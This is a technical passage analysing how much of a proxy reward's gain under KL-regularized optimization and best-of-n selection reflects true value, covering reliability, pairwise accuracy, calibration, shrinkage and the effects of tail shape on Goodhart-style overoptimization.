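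$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] - \mathbb{E}[V] = \rho\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}[U]\bigr).$$

Tilting, best-of-n (drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score), and discarding every output below a threshold all select on U alone. They need different KL divergences for the same proxy gain, but the fraction of that gain that is true value is ρ for all of them. This is because the expected true value is a linear function of the score. If the function were curved, two policies with the same mean score could differ in mean true value, because one might spread its scores more widely.

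Therefore, no method of this kind can beat the tilt at a fixed KL divergence. The proxy gain is at most √(2K) times the standard deviation of U, so the true gain is at most ρ times that bound, which equals the √ρ·σ_V√(2K) found above. Transforming the score before optimizing cannot help either, since a function of U contains no information that U lacks.

*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this limit for rewards of any shape and for several proxies at once. It splits the variance of the true reward into the variance of its expected value given the proxies and the average variance that remains once the proxies are known. No function of the proxies can predict the true reward with a mean squared error below that remainder. In both examples here the remainder is 0.8, out of a total variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Reducing it requires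 information about V that the proxies don't contain.

Reinforcement learning only approximates selection on U alone, since a gradient step can also change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues note that such changes add KL divergence without affecting either reward. In that case the real share stays the same. Their experiments used the score of a large reward model, the gold reward, in place of true value, and smaller reward models as proxies. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but the two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the two rewards and then peaked at a higher gold reward.

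In the same experiments, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The identity rules this out, because ρ is positive. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors broke the lemma's assumptions or that other effects contributed. They mainly suspect that optimization moved the outputs away from those the reward models were trained on.

### Many prompts, one penalty

The variances in all these formulas belong to a single prompt. With one β for many prompts, the overall real share is the average gain in true value divided by the average gain in proxy reward, and β cancels:

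$$\text{overall real share} = \frac{\text{average of } \sigma_V^2}{\text{average of } (\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2)}.$$

True value's share of the total proxy gain is an average of the prompts' reliabilities, weighted by their proxy variances, so prompts with more variable scores count more. Suppose half of the prompts have σ_V = 2 and σ_X = 1, and the other half have σ_V = 3 and σ_X = 6. The reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and their unweighted average is 0.5. At β = 5, the proxy gains 1 on the first kind of prompt, of which 0.8 is real, and 9 on the second, of which 1.8 is real. The overall share is 2.6 out of 10, or 26 percent. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation before training would weight the reliabilities by standard deviation instead of variance, raising the share to 35 percent.

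The comparison at a fixed KL divergence also holds if the budget is an average over prompts, as it is for Aouad and colleagues. The policy's average true gain is then the gain from a perfect proxy multiplied by the square root of the overall share. In the example, the average divergence is 0.5 nats and the average true gain is 1.3, compared with 2.55 for a perfect proxy.

Differences between prompts in average quality do not count toward any of these variances. If every response to one prompt scores 10 points higher, the tilt on that prompt stays the same. A reliability computed from responses pooled across prompts can therefore be badly wrong. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of pooling on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with GPT-5 as the judge. Differences between prompts accounted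 for 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 percent in the judge's scores. The correlation between the two was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. If the errors were independent of value, the squares of these correlations would be reliabilities, 0.22 for the pooled data and 0.07 for responses to the same prompt, which are the ones optimization compares.

Landesberg's data also allow a rough check of the √ρ factor. If scores are Gaussian, picking the best of four responses by proxy should achieve a fraction √ρ of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice, where √ρ is the within-prompt correlation. For five judges tested on a shared set of 500 prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 and the fractions from 19 to 69 percent, with each fraction within six percentage points of the correlation. This agreement is closer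 than expected, given that the main GPT-5 judge gave identical scores to two thirds of the response pairs and Gaussian scores would not tie. The agreement was weaker on two other benchmarks, where the correlation was about 0.62 but the fraction was 87 percent on one and 50 percent on the other.

Reliability also depends on which responses are compared. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main comparison, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the fraction of the possible improvement rose from 21 to 67 percent, with no change to the judge. The bad responses increased the variance of true value, and the judge could easily recognize them. A developer whose reference policy rarely produces such responses would overestimate the share of the proxy gain that is true value by including them in the test set.

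## Estimating the real share from accuracy and calibration

Developers rarely observe true value as a number, so they cannot compute its variance directly. They usually have comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs. A proxy's accuracy is the fraction of these pairs that it ranks the same way the person does. If true value and proxy reward are jointly Gaussian, accuracy on random pairs determines the correlation between them. The real share also depends on the proxy's scale. It equals the squared correlation if the error is independent noise, but it is 1 if the proxy is calibrated, meaning its score is the best estimate of true value.

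### From accuracy to correlation

Let r be the correlation between V and U over outputs for one prompt, and draw two outputs independently from the reference policy. The difference in their true values and the difference in their scores are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation r. Each in units of its own standard deviation, the value difference is a and the score difference is ra + √(1 − r²)·b, where a and b are independent standard Gaussians. The proxy ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign.

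Now treat (a, b) as a point in the plane. The difference in value changes sign across one line through the origin, and the difference in score changes sign across another. The angle between the lines is arccos(r), and the signs disagree in the two opposite wedges between them. Since a and b are independent standard Gaussians, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction, so it falls in the wedges with probability 2·arccos(r)/(2π). The accuracy A is therefore

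$$A = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

Statisticians know this result as a formula for Kendall's τ, the rate of correctly ordered pairs minus the rate of wrongly ordered ones. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) calls it Greiner's relation, after a 1909 paper, while *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) credits Esscher.

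For an independent error, r² is the reliability ρ, so

$$\rho = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right), \qquad \frac{\sigma_X}{\sigma_V} = \tan\bigl(\pi(1-A)\bigr).$$

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same Gaussian model to relate accuracy to the real share. They wrote accuracy as an integral and computed it numerically because they judged it too complex to solve analytically. But the integral has a closed form, 1 − arctan(σ_X/σ_V)/π, which is the formula above in other variables.

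| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation r | Reliability r² | σ_X / σ_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 6.3 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The correlation column also gives the fraction of a perfect proxy's true gain that the proxy achieves at the same KL divergence. A proxy that ranks only 65 percent of pairs correctly achieves 45 percent of that gain.

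The two example proxies with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 looked identical during training, with the same proxy gain and KL divergence at every β. Their accuracies on comparisons are 85 and 65 percent, however, so a hundred labeled pairs would usually be enough to tell them apart. Estimating reliability precisely takes more data. With 1,000 pairs and a measured accuracy of 75 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reliability runs from about 0.42 to 0.58.

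### Reported accuracies

Published accuracies vary widely, even for a single model. The best reward model in Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *Skywork-Reward-V2*, has 8 billion parameters and ranks 97.8 percent of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test set. It scores 96.0 percent on RM-Bench (which varies the style of the answers), 83.4 percent on the difficult tasks of JudgeBench, and 79.8 percent on the human preferences in PPE. Under the formula, these accuracies would correspond to reliabilities of 0.995, 0.98, 0.75 and 0.65.

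Most other models do worse on human preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies from 52 to 71 percent on the PPE preferences, which are equivalent to reliabilities between 0.01 and 0.36. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a particular user wants, and no model exceeds 76 percent in any domain.

The arcsine formula does not apply to accuracies measured on yes-or-no verdicts instead of pairs, such as those in *OSReward* (2026), which evaluates judges of AI agents that operate computers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reaches 89.7 percent, and the paper gives about 90 percent as a common working standard for a training reward.

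### Pairs that are not random draws

The formula assumes that both outputs are random draws from the reference policy for the same prompt. But benchmark designers choose pairs with a clear right answer, or pairs that are hard to judge. When the true values in a pair differ by exactly δ, a proxy with independent Gaussian error ranks the pair correctly with probability Φ(δ/(√2·σ_X)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If σ_V = σ_X = 1, accuracy on random pairs is 75 percent. The same proxy scores 98 percent on pairs that are 3 units apart and 64 percent on pairs that are half a unit apart. Applying the formula to those two figures would give reliabilities of 0.997 and 0.18, when the true reliability is 0.5.

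*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, shows how far a test set can be from random draws. Most items have one correct and three incorrect answers, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. The answers come from 20 models and from people. For some items the designers instructed a model to insert subtle factual errors, and for others they altered the prompt so that the answers would miss the point of the original. A developer's reference policy may seldom make those mistakes.

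Accuracy also depends on style. Liu and colleagues report that INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, has accuracies of 92, 80 and 54 percent under RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard style conditions. These would correspond to reliabilities of 0.94, 0.65 and 0.02. The reliability for a given reference policy depends on how style and substance vary together in that policy's own outputs, so none of these three values is that reliability.

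Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's outputs differ from those in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts the outcome of optimization better when it is measured on responses from the model to be optimized, and got mixed results. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different fractions of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Accuracy on RewardBench's own responses had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n and 0.61 with that of reinforcement learning. With responses from the model to be optimized, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.65. However, they were testing how well accuracy identifies the best of several proxies. A test set that inflates every accuracy equally can still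 be used for that, but it will lead to an overestimate of the real share.

### Errors in the labels

Test sets with carefully verified answers have few labeling errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) rechecked 50 of the RewardBench items that its top models most often got wrong and found 98 percent agreement with the original labels. Ordinary preference data are much noisier. Wang, He and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63 percent for Anthropic's HH dataset, an early collection of human preferences. In another dataset, MultiPref, some raters preferred one response and some preferred the other in 46 percent of the pairs.

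We can correct for this noise if we know how often raters agree. Suppose that each rater judges an output by its true value plus personal Gaussian noise, independent of the proxy's error and of other raters' noise. Let s be the correlation between one rater's judgments and true value. The judgments of two raters then have correlation s², and those of a rater and the proxy have correlation rs. Applying the arcsine formula to the raters' agreement rate H and to the measured accuracy A, and then eliminating s, gives

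$$r^2 = \frac{\sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(A-\tfrac12\right)\right)}{\sin\!\left(\pi\left(H-\tfrac12\right)\right)}.$$

If two raters agree 63 percent of the time, s² is 0.40, and even a perfect proxy would match a single rater on 72 percent of random pairs. A measured accuracy of 65 percent then implies a reliability of 0.52, compared with 0.21 if we ignore rater noise. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), raters who compared videos from different generators agreed 59.4 percent of the time, which would limit a perfect proxy to 68 percent accuracy.

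A perfect proxy would agree more often with the average of several raters than with a single rater. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings of each of 15 responses to 50 open-ended prompts. If raters are as noisy as the 63 percent figure suggests, a perfect proxy would agree with the average of 25 raters on 92 percent of random pairs.

The correction can also fail. Raters may share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn it. This raises the agreement rate and the measured accuracy without making the proxy better. Raters may also disagree because they want different things, and the formula then treats the average taste as true value. Published agreement rates also depend on how the data were cleaned. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect)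 of 0.89. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar of up to five annotations per pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely, so this figure is a poor guide to how often two unselected raters would agree.

### Noisy and calibrated proxies

Even a perfect measurement of accuracy leaves the real share undetermined, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer doubles every score, the accuracy and the correlation stay the same, but a given policy's proxy gain doubles and the real share halves. For jointly Gaussian V and U, the real share is the slope of the expected true value as a function of the score:

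$$\text{real share} = r\,\frac{\sigma_V}{\sigma_U}.$$

If U is true value plus independent noise, σ_U = σ_V/r and the real share is r². The noise makes the scores more spread out than the true values. A calibrated proxy has scores that are less spread out. Let D be everything the proxy can use to judge an output, and let U = E[V | D], the average true value of outputs that look the same to it. Averaging over all the data that lead to the same score gives

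$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = U.$$

Selecting on U alone does not change the average true value at each score, so the mean of V rises by exactly as much as the mean of U, and the real share is 1. This holds for any distribution with finite means.

A calibrated proxy can still make large errors. Suppose that V = 2P + Q, where P and Q are independent standard Gaussians and the proxy can depend only on P. The best estimate of V is then U = 2P, and the error is −Q. This error has a standard deviation of 1, as in the first example of independent noise, but here it depends on V. A higher Q raises the true value and lowers the error, so the proxy tends to underrate the best outputs and overrate the worst. Optimizing the proxy doesn't change the distribution of Q, so the average true value rises as much as the average proxy score.

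The two kinds of proxy compare as follows when they have the same correlation r with true value.

| | Value plus independent noise | Calibrated proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Error is independent of | true value | the score |
| Standard deviation of U | σ_V / r | r σ_V |
| Accuracy on random pairs | 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π | the same |
| Real share | r² | 1 |
| True gain at KL divergence K | r σ_V √(2K) | the same |

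So a proxy with 75 percent accuracy can have a real share of 0.5 or 1. In both cases, it achieves 71 percent of the true gain that a perfect proxy would achieve at the same KL divergence.

Finding the real share therefore requires a unit for true value. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether one exists, because if people can only compare outputs, there may be no meaningful numerical reward beyond the ranking of outputs. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models, supplies a unit by assuming that a person prefers the output whose value is higher by d with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Developers can then group pairs of outputs by their difference in score and check whether people choose the higher-scoring output as often as this formula predicts.

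A reward model that passes this test predicts preferences correctly, but its scores are slightly too compressed to be calibrated for true value. Suppose σ_V = 1 in Bradley–Terry units and r² = 0.5. Given both scores, the difference in true value between two outputs still has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the preference probability over this uncertainty moves it toward one half. The score differences that best fit people's choices are therefore about 15 percent smaller than the expected differences in true value, and the real share is nearly 1.2.

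Reward models trained on enough noisy human labels should be closer to calibrated models than to value plus independent noise, at least on outputs like those in the training data. Squaring the correlation would then underestimate their real share. Overfitting has the opposite effect because it spreads out the scores. Labels without noise also spread them out. Gao and colleagues used such labels in their experiments, where the gold reward always determined the preferred output, however small the difference, so they had to rescale their proxy scores afterwards to match the gold model's preference probabilities.

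### Shrinking a noisy proxy

If the error is independent Gaussian noise with a known reliability, a developer can calibrate the proxy by shrinking its scores toward their mean:

$$\tilde U = \mathbb{E}[V] + \rho\,\bigl(U - \mathbb{E}[U]\bigr).$$

By the lemma on what a high score predicts, this is E[V | U]. Shrinking does not create a new family of optimal policies, however. The constants cancel when we rescale the probabilities, and

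$$e^{\tilde U/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{\rho U/\beta},$$

so tilting on the shrunken proxy at β is the same as tilting on the original at β/ρ.

The example proxy has a reliability of 0.2, and at β = 1 it gains 5 while true value gains 1. Tilting on the shrunken proxy at β = 0.2 gives exactly the same policy. The shrunken proxy gains 1, which is an accurate forecast of the true gain. Shrinking does not increase the true gain, which is still √ρ·σ_V√(2K) at any KL divergence K.

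The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. Gao and colleagues note that their rescaling "does not affect BoN at all" and probably had no effect on reinforcement learning either, since their optimizer adjusts for the scale of the loss and most of their runs had no KL penalty. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With five responses per prompt, the rank correlation with the outcome of best-of-n was about 0.66 for accuracy and only 0.17 for calibration error. For reinforcement learning, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.06.

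The reward's scale can also matter when a training run has limited length. Razin and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward varies little among the policy's likely outputs, even if the reward ranks every pair correctly. Shrinking the reward multiplies its variance by ρ², so it could slow training unless the developer normalizes the rewards or adjusts the learning rate.

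Shrinking helps a developer choose how hard to optimize. If each nat of divergence is as bad as losing one unit of true value V, tilting on the original proxy U at β = 1 gives a net loss. Tilting on the shrunken proxy Ũ at β = 1 is the same as tilting on U at β = 5, which gives a small net gain. No other method that selects on U alone gives a larger net gain, because the average of Ũ equals the average of V for all such methods.

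When many prompts share a single β, shrinking the scores can also improve the true gain at a fixed KL divergence. In the earlier example, which had two kinds of prompts with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, β = 5 gave an average true gain of 1.3 at an average KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Without shrinkage, 90 percent of that divergence goes to the prompts with noisy scores. If the developer multiplies the scores by 0.8 on the reliable prompts and by 0.2 on the noisy ones, β = 1.58 gives the same average divergence and an average true gain of 1.58. The scores keep their order within each prompt, but a larger share of the divergence goes to the reliable prompts.

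If noise differs between responses to the same prompt, the right amount of shrinkage differs too, and shrinking can change which response ranks highest. Wang, He and colleagues tried a simpler adjustment, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations of the reward model's uncertainty from each score. This raised average accuracy on PPE's correctness tasks from 57.6 to 57.8 percent when choosing among 32 responses.

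## Errors that are not Gaussian but still lighter than exponential

If the error is independent of true value and both have tails lighter than every exponential, stronger optimization never lowers the mean of true value, even if neither distribution is Gaussian. If true value has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as β falls to zero. The real share, however, can fall toward zero or rise toward one, depending on whether the error or the true value has the fatter upper tail.

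### Why true value keeps growing

The result is Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues. It assumes that V and X are light-tailed, that V is unbounded and that U has a continuous distribution. It concludes that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0^+} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V] = \infty.$$

If V and X are independent and super-exponentially light, the proof is short because the tilt factorizes. V has the same distribution under π_β as it would under a tilt on V alone with strength λ = 1/β, so we can ignore X. Similarly, *Central Limit Theorem for Rényi Divergence of Infinite Order* (2024) states that tilting a sum of independent sub-Gaussian variables is the same as tilting each one by the same amount and adding the results.

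The mean of V changes with λ at a rate equal to the tilted variance of V, so it never falls. It remains to show that the mean eventually passes every level c below V's upper limit. Choose a level d between c and that limit, so that P(V > d) is positive. Write (c − V)⁺ for the amount by which an output falls short of c, which is zero if V is at least c. Since V is never less than c − (c − V)⁺,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V] \;\ge\; c - \frac{\mathbb{E}\!\left[(c-V)^+ e^{\lambda V}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda V}\right]}.$$

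Only outputs with V below c contribute to the numerator, and their weights are at most exp(λc). The denominator is at least P(V > d)·exp(λd), from the outputs above d alone. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V] \;\ge\; c - \frac{\mathbb{E}\!\left[(c-V)^+\right]}{P(V>d)}\; e^{-\lambda(d-c)}.$$

The last term goes to zero as λ grows, so the mean of V ends up at c or above. This holds for every c below V's upper limit, so the mean tends to that limit, or to infinity if V has no upper limit.

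For a standard Gaussian V with c = 3 and d = 4, the bound guarantees a mean of at least 2.9998 at β = 0.05. The actual mean is 20, so the bound is crude, but using it doesn't require knowing the distribution's shape. The proof also doesn't require U to be continuous. No training run takes β to zero, so the first half of the argument is more useful in practice. It shows that, at any β, lowering β slightly gives at least as much true value.

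### Gaps in the printed theorem

The formal statement of Theorem 4 omits independence, although the heading above it and the paper's discussion of limitations mention it. The theorem fails without this condition. If V is Gaussian and X = −2V, both are light-tailed, but U = −V, so optimization lowers true value without limit. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* presents the same theorem and mentions independence in the surrounding text, but its formal statement omits both independence and the condition that V is unbounded.

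The printed proof has a gap as well. It takes the median c of the proxy reward under the optimal policy and splits the mean of V into the halves below and above it. Since V is on average at least as high in the upper half as overall, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V \mid U < c] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V].$$

The proof then lets β go to zero and concludes that the sum is infinite because its second term is. But that term is half the quantity whose limit the theorem concerns, so this step assumes the conclusion. The proof also equates the first term with c, which is a median of U, not a mean of V. Rearranging the inequality shows only that the overall mean of V is at least its mean in the lower half. The factorization shows that the theorem is still true once its conditions are complete.

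A further problem is that Kwa and colleagues count exponential tails as light. Suppose the true value V is a standard Gaussian and the error X is exponential with rate 1. For β above 1, the optimal policy raises V by 1/β. As β falls to 1, the mean error goes to infinity, and no optimum exists for β at or below 1. No optimal policy therefore raises V by even one standard deviation, so the theorem's conclusion fails. Requiring super-exponentially light tails for both V and X removes the problem.

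El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found a similar plateau for selection above a threshold t. In their model the true goal v is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once t is high enough, raising it further no longer changes the expected value of v. With an error of rate 10, the plateau is at 0.90, the same value that tilting approaches as β falls to its critical value of 0.1. The two agree because, at a high threshold, the error exceeds t − v with probability proportional to exp(10v). Selection therefore weights each v by exp(10v), which is a tilt of strength 10, and raising t further does not change these relative weights.

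### Tails that fall like exp(−|x|^p/p)

To see how fast value and error grow, we need specific distributions. A convenient family has densities proportional to

$$e^{-|x|^p/p}, \qquad p > 1.$$

The tails get thinner as p increases. They are exponential at p = 1, the distribution is the standard Gaussian at p = 2, and for very large p it is nearly uniform between −1 and 1.

After a tilt of strength λ, the exponent for positive x is λx − x^p/p. Its slope is λ − x^(p−1), so the density peaks at

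$$\Delta = \lambda^{1/(p-1)}.$$

For large λ the tilted distribution is narrow compared with its distance from zero, so its mean is close to this peak. Biret, Broniatowski and Cao (2013), in *A sharp Abelian theorem for the Laplace transform*, prove this for a wide class of densities exp(−g(x)), where g grows faster than linearly. The tilted mean approaches the point where g has slope λ, and the variance approaches the derivative of that point with respect to λ.

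The logarithm of the normalizer is close to the exponent at the peak:

$$\log Z \approx \lambda\Delta - \frac{\Delta^p}{p} = \left(1-\frac1p\right)\lambda^{p/(p-1)}.$$

Subtracting this from λ times the mean gives the KL divergence, and solving for the shift gives the counterpart of the square-root law:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\lambda^{p/(p-1)}}{p} = \frac{\Delta^p}{p}, \qquad \Delta \approx (p\,\mathrm{KL})^{1/p}.$$

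| p | Shift in the mean | Variance after tilting | KL divergence | Shift at 50 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | λ² | 2λ | λ³/1.5 | 17.8 |
| 2 (Gaussian) | λ | 1 | λ²/2 | 10 |
| 4 | λ^(1/3) | λ^(−2/3)/3 | λ^(4/3)/4 | 3.8 |

These formulas are exact for the Gaussian, and for p = 1.5 they quickly become accurate as λ grows. At λ = 1 the formula gives a shift of 1, and the true shift is 1.48. At λ = 2 the values are 4 and 4.28, and at λ = 5 they are 25 and 25.1.

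Tails can also be much thinner than any in this family. Biret and colleagues give the example of a density proportional to exp(−e^(x−1)) for positive x, whose tilted mean grows only like 1 + log λ. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this mean from about 3.3 to about 5.6.

The penalty in the objective, β times the KL divergence, is about 1/p of the gain, or half for a Gaussian and two thirds for p = 1.5. This fits an exact identity from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which holds for rewards of any shape that can be tilted:

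$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U] - \mathbb{E}[U] = \beta\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\right).$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. For a Gaussian, its two terms are equal, so the penalty is exactly half the gain. With a fatter tail, the first term is larger.

Biret and colleagues also prove that, for every p, the tilted distribution, once centered and rescaled, approaches a Gaussian as λ grows. So if the rewards of a strongly optimized policy look Gaussian, a developer can't infer that the reference policy's rewards had Gaussian tails.

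### How the real share changes

Since the tilt acts on V and X separately, the Jeffreys identity applies to each of them. The factor β cancels from the ratio of the gains, so

$$\text{real share} = \frac{J_V}{J_V + J_X},$$

where J_V and J_X are the Jeffreys divergences between the original and tilted distributions of V and X. For two Gaussians, both divergences grow like λ² and the ratio is constant. For other shapes they can grow at different rates.

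Let true value V be a standard Gaussian (p = 2), and let the error X have a fatter tail, with p = 1.5. True value then gains λ, while the error gains about λ². The variance of X under the reference policy is 1.27, so the real share starts at the reliability, 0.44. It falls toward zero as λ grows, although true value still grows without limit, as Theorem 4 requires. If we swap the two distributions, the share starts at 0.56 and rises toward one. The table covers both cases.

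| β | Gain of the Gaussian part | Gain of the fatter-tailed part | KL divergence (nats) | Real share if V is Gaussian | Real share if the error is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 95 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 716 | 9% | 91% |

The part with the fatter tail gains more because reaching its extreme values takes less KL divergence. In this family, raising a part's mean slightly above x adds about x^(p−1) nats per unit of increase. The optimal policy raises both means until this rate reaches λ for each part. At λ = 10, the mean of a Gaussian part (p = 2) stops at 10, while the mean of a part with p = 1.5 reaches 100, where √x = 10.

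When the error X has the fatter tail, V's share of each additional gain in proxy reward is smaller than the table suggests. A small increase in λ raises the mean of each variable in proportion to its tilted variance, which is 1 for V and about 2λ for X. At β = 0.1, V accounts for about 5 percent of a small further increase in the proxy reward, compared with 9 percent of the increase so far.

The proxy reward is the sum of the same two distributions in both arrangements, so it has the same distribution in both. A developer therefore couldn't tell from proxy scores alone, however many there were, whether 9 or 91 percent of the gain at β = 0.1 is real. Comparisons by human raters would help only a little. If the arcsine formula for Gaussian variables is a fair guide, the proxy would rank about 73 percent of random pairs correctly in one arrangement and 77 percent in the other. Random pairs mostly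 test the middle of the distribution, but the outcome at small β depends on the tails.

Even when value and error have tails of the same shape, value's share of the gain can change as β falls. Stretching a variable in this family by a factor s multiplies its gain at a given λ by s^(p/(p−1)). If V is stretched by 2 and X is not, the reliability is 0.8 for every p, and the share starts at that value. As β falls, the share rises to 0.89 if p = 1.5, falls to 0.72 if p = 4, and stays at 0.8 only in the Gaussian case, p = 2.

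Outside this family, V's share of the gain is constant for some non-Gaussian pairs. If V is the sum of four independent copies of some variable and X is a fifth independent copy, tilting shifts every copy equally, so V accounts for exactly four fifths of the gain at every β, whatever the distribution of the copies. This would apply to a score that adds up five independent checks with the same distribution, where four measure real quality and one measures something irrelevant.

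Developers who can observe true value on a sample of outputs don't need to know the shape of the tails to estimate the gain at moderate β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in any quantity equals its covariance, under the reference policy, with the tilting weight. For true value,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V] - \mathbb{E}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(V,\; \frac{e^{U/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

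The method was tested on the gain in the optimized reward itself, for summaries and for the safety of replies to harmful prompts. The estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly at small β. The method can't replace knowledge of the tail when optimization is strong, because a weighted average over a sample never exceeds the sample's highest value. At β = 0.2, the policies in the table favor outputs so rare (95 nats) that no sample will contain them.

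### Comparison at a fixed KL divergence

At a fixed KL divergence, an independent error reduces the true gain, and the size of the reduction depends on the error's shape. When V is Gaussian and X has p = 1.5, the total divergence K is about λ²/2 + λ³/1.5. The second term dominates when λ is large, which gives

$$\text{gain in } V \approx (1.5\,K)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{gain in } V \text{ with a perfect proxy} = (2K)^{1/2}.$$

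True gain grows without limit under both the noisy and the perfect proxy, but it grows more slowly under the noisy one. The noisy proxy achieves 53 percent of the perfect proxy's true gain at a KL divergence of 7.1 nats, 36 percent at 95 nats and 26 percent at 716 nats. With a Gaussian error, the percentage would stay at √ρ, or 66 percent here. In the reverse case, where the error is Gaussian and V has the fatter tail, the percentages at the same three divergences are about 82, 91 and 95, so the share of true gain lost to the error becomes negligible as the divergence grows.

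A fatter-tailed error can also make training look more successful than it is. At a KL divergence of 95 nats, the proxy with the p = 1.5 error gains 30, of which 5 is true value. With a Gaussian error of the same variance, the proxy would gain 21, of which 9 is true value. Mroueh suggests looking for reference policies whose rewards have fatter tails, because this raises the maximum reward achievable at a given KL divergence. That is sound advice for increasing the reward being optimized, but if the fatter tail comes from the error, the true gain is lower.

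The guarantee in Theorem 4 can be weak when the error's tails are only slightly lighter than exponential. Let V be a standard Gaussian again and let X have p = 1.1. The variance of X is 1.77, so the reliability is 0.36, and the proxy looks normal on ordinary outputs. But optimization now raises the error by about λ¹⁰, which requires a divergence of λ¹¹/1.1 nats. To raise V by 3 standard deviations, the optimal policy needs β = 1/3 and a divergence of about 160,000 nats, compared with 4.5 nats for a perfect proxy. With 1,000 nats, it raises V by only 1.9. The mean of V does go to infinity as β falls to zero, but no real training run would get far toward that limit.

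### Bounded errors

If the error X has a maximum, its mean can't exceed that maximum, so its gain levels off. The gain in an unbounded true value keeps growing, so the share of the total gain that is real tends to one.

For example, let V be a standard Gaussian and let the error X be +2 or −2 with equal probability. The error variance is 4 and the reliability is 0.2. Tilting raises the mean error to 2·tanh(2λ), which is 1.93 at β = 1. The real share is 34 percent at β = 1, 50 percent at β = 0.5 and 83 percent at β = 0.1. With a Gaussian error of the same variance, the real share would stay at 20 percent.

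The error's contribution to the KL divergence also stops growing once the policy produces only outputs with the maximum error. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the divergence from tilting a bounded reward tends to −log P(maximum) if some outputs attain the maximum. In this example that limit is log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.5 the total divergence is therefore 2.7 nats, and true value gains 2, compared with 2.3 for a perfect proxy at the same divergence. The Gaussian error would have added 8 nats instead of 0.69. If no output attains the maximum, the divergence keeps growing, though for a uniform error it grows only like the logarithm of λ.

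Bounding the proxy reward, which *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proposes as a remedy for heavy-tailed errors, is different from bounding the error. Suppose that the true value V and the error X are independent standard Gaussians, and a developer clips their sum at 3. All outputs that reach the cap get the same score, so among them the error after clipping falls as V rises and is no longer independent of it. As β goes to zero, the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to outputs at the cap, which has a gain in true value of 1.75 and a divergence of 4.1 nats. Without clipping, the same divergence gives a gain of 2.0, and smaller values of β give more.

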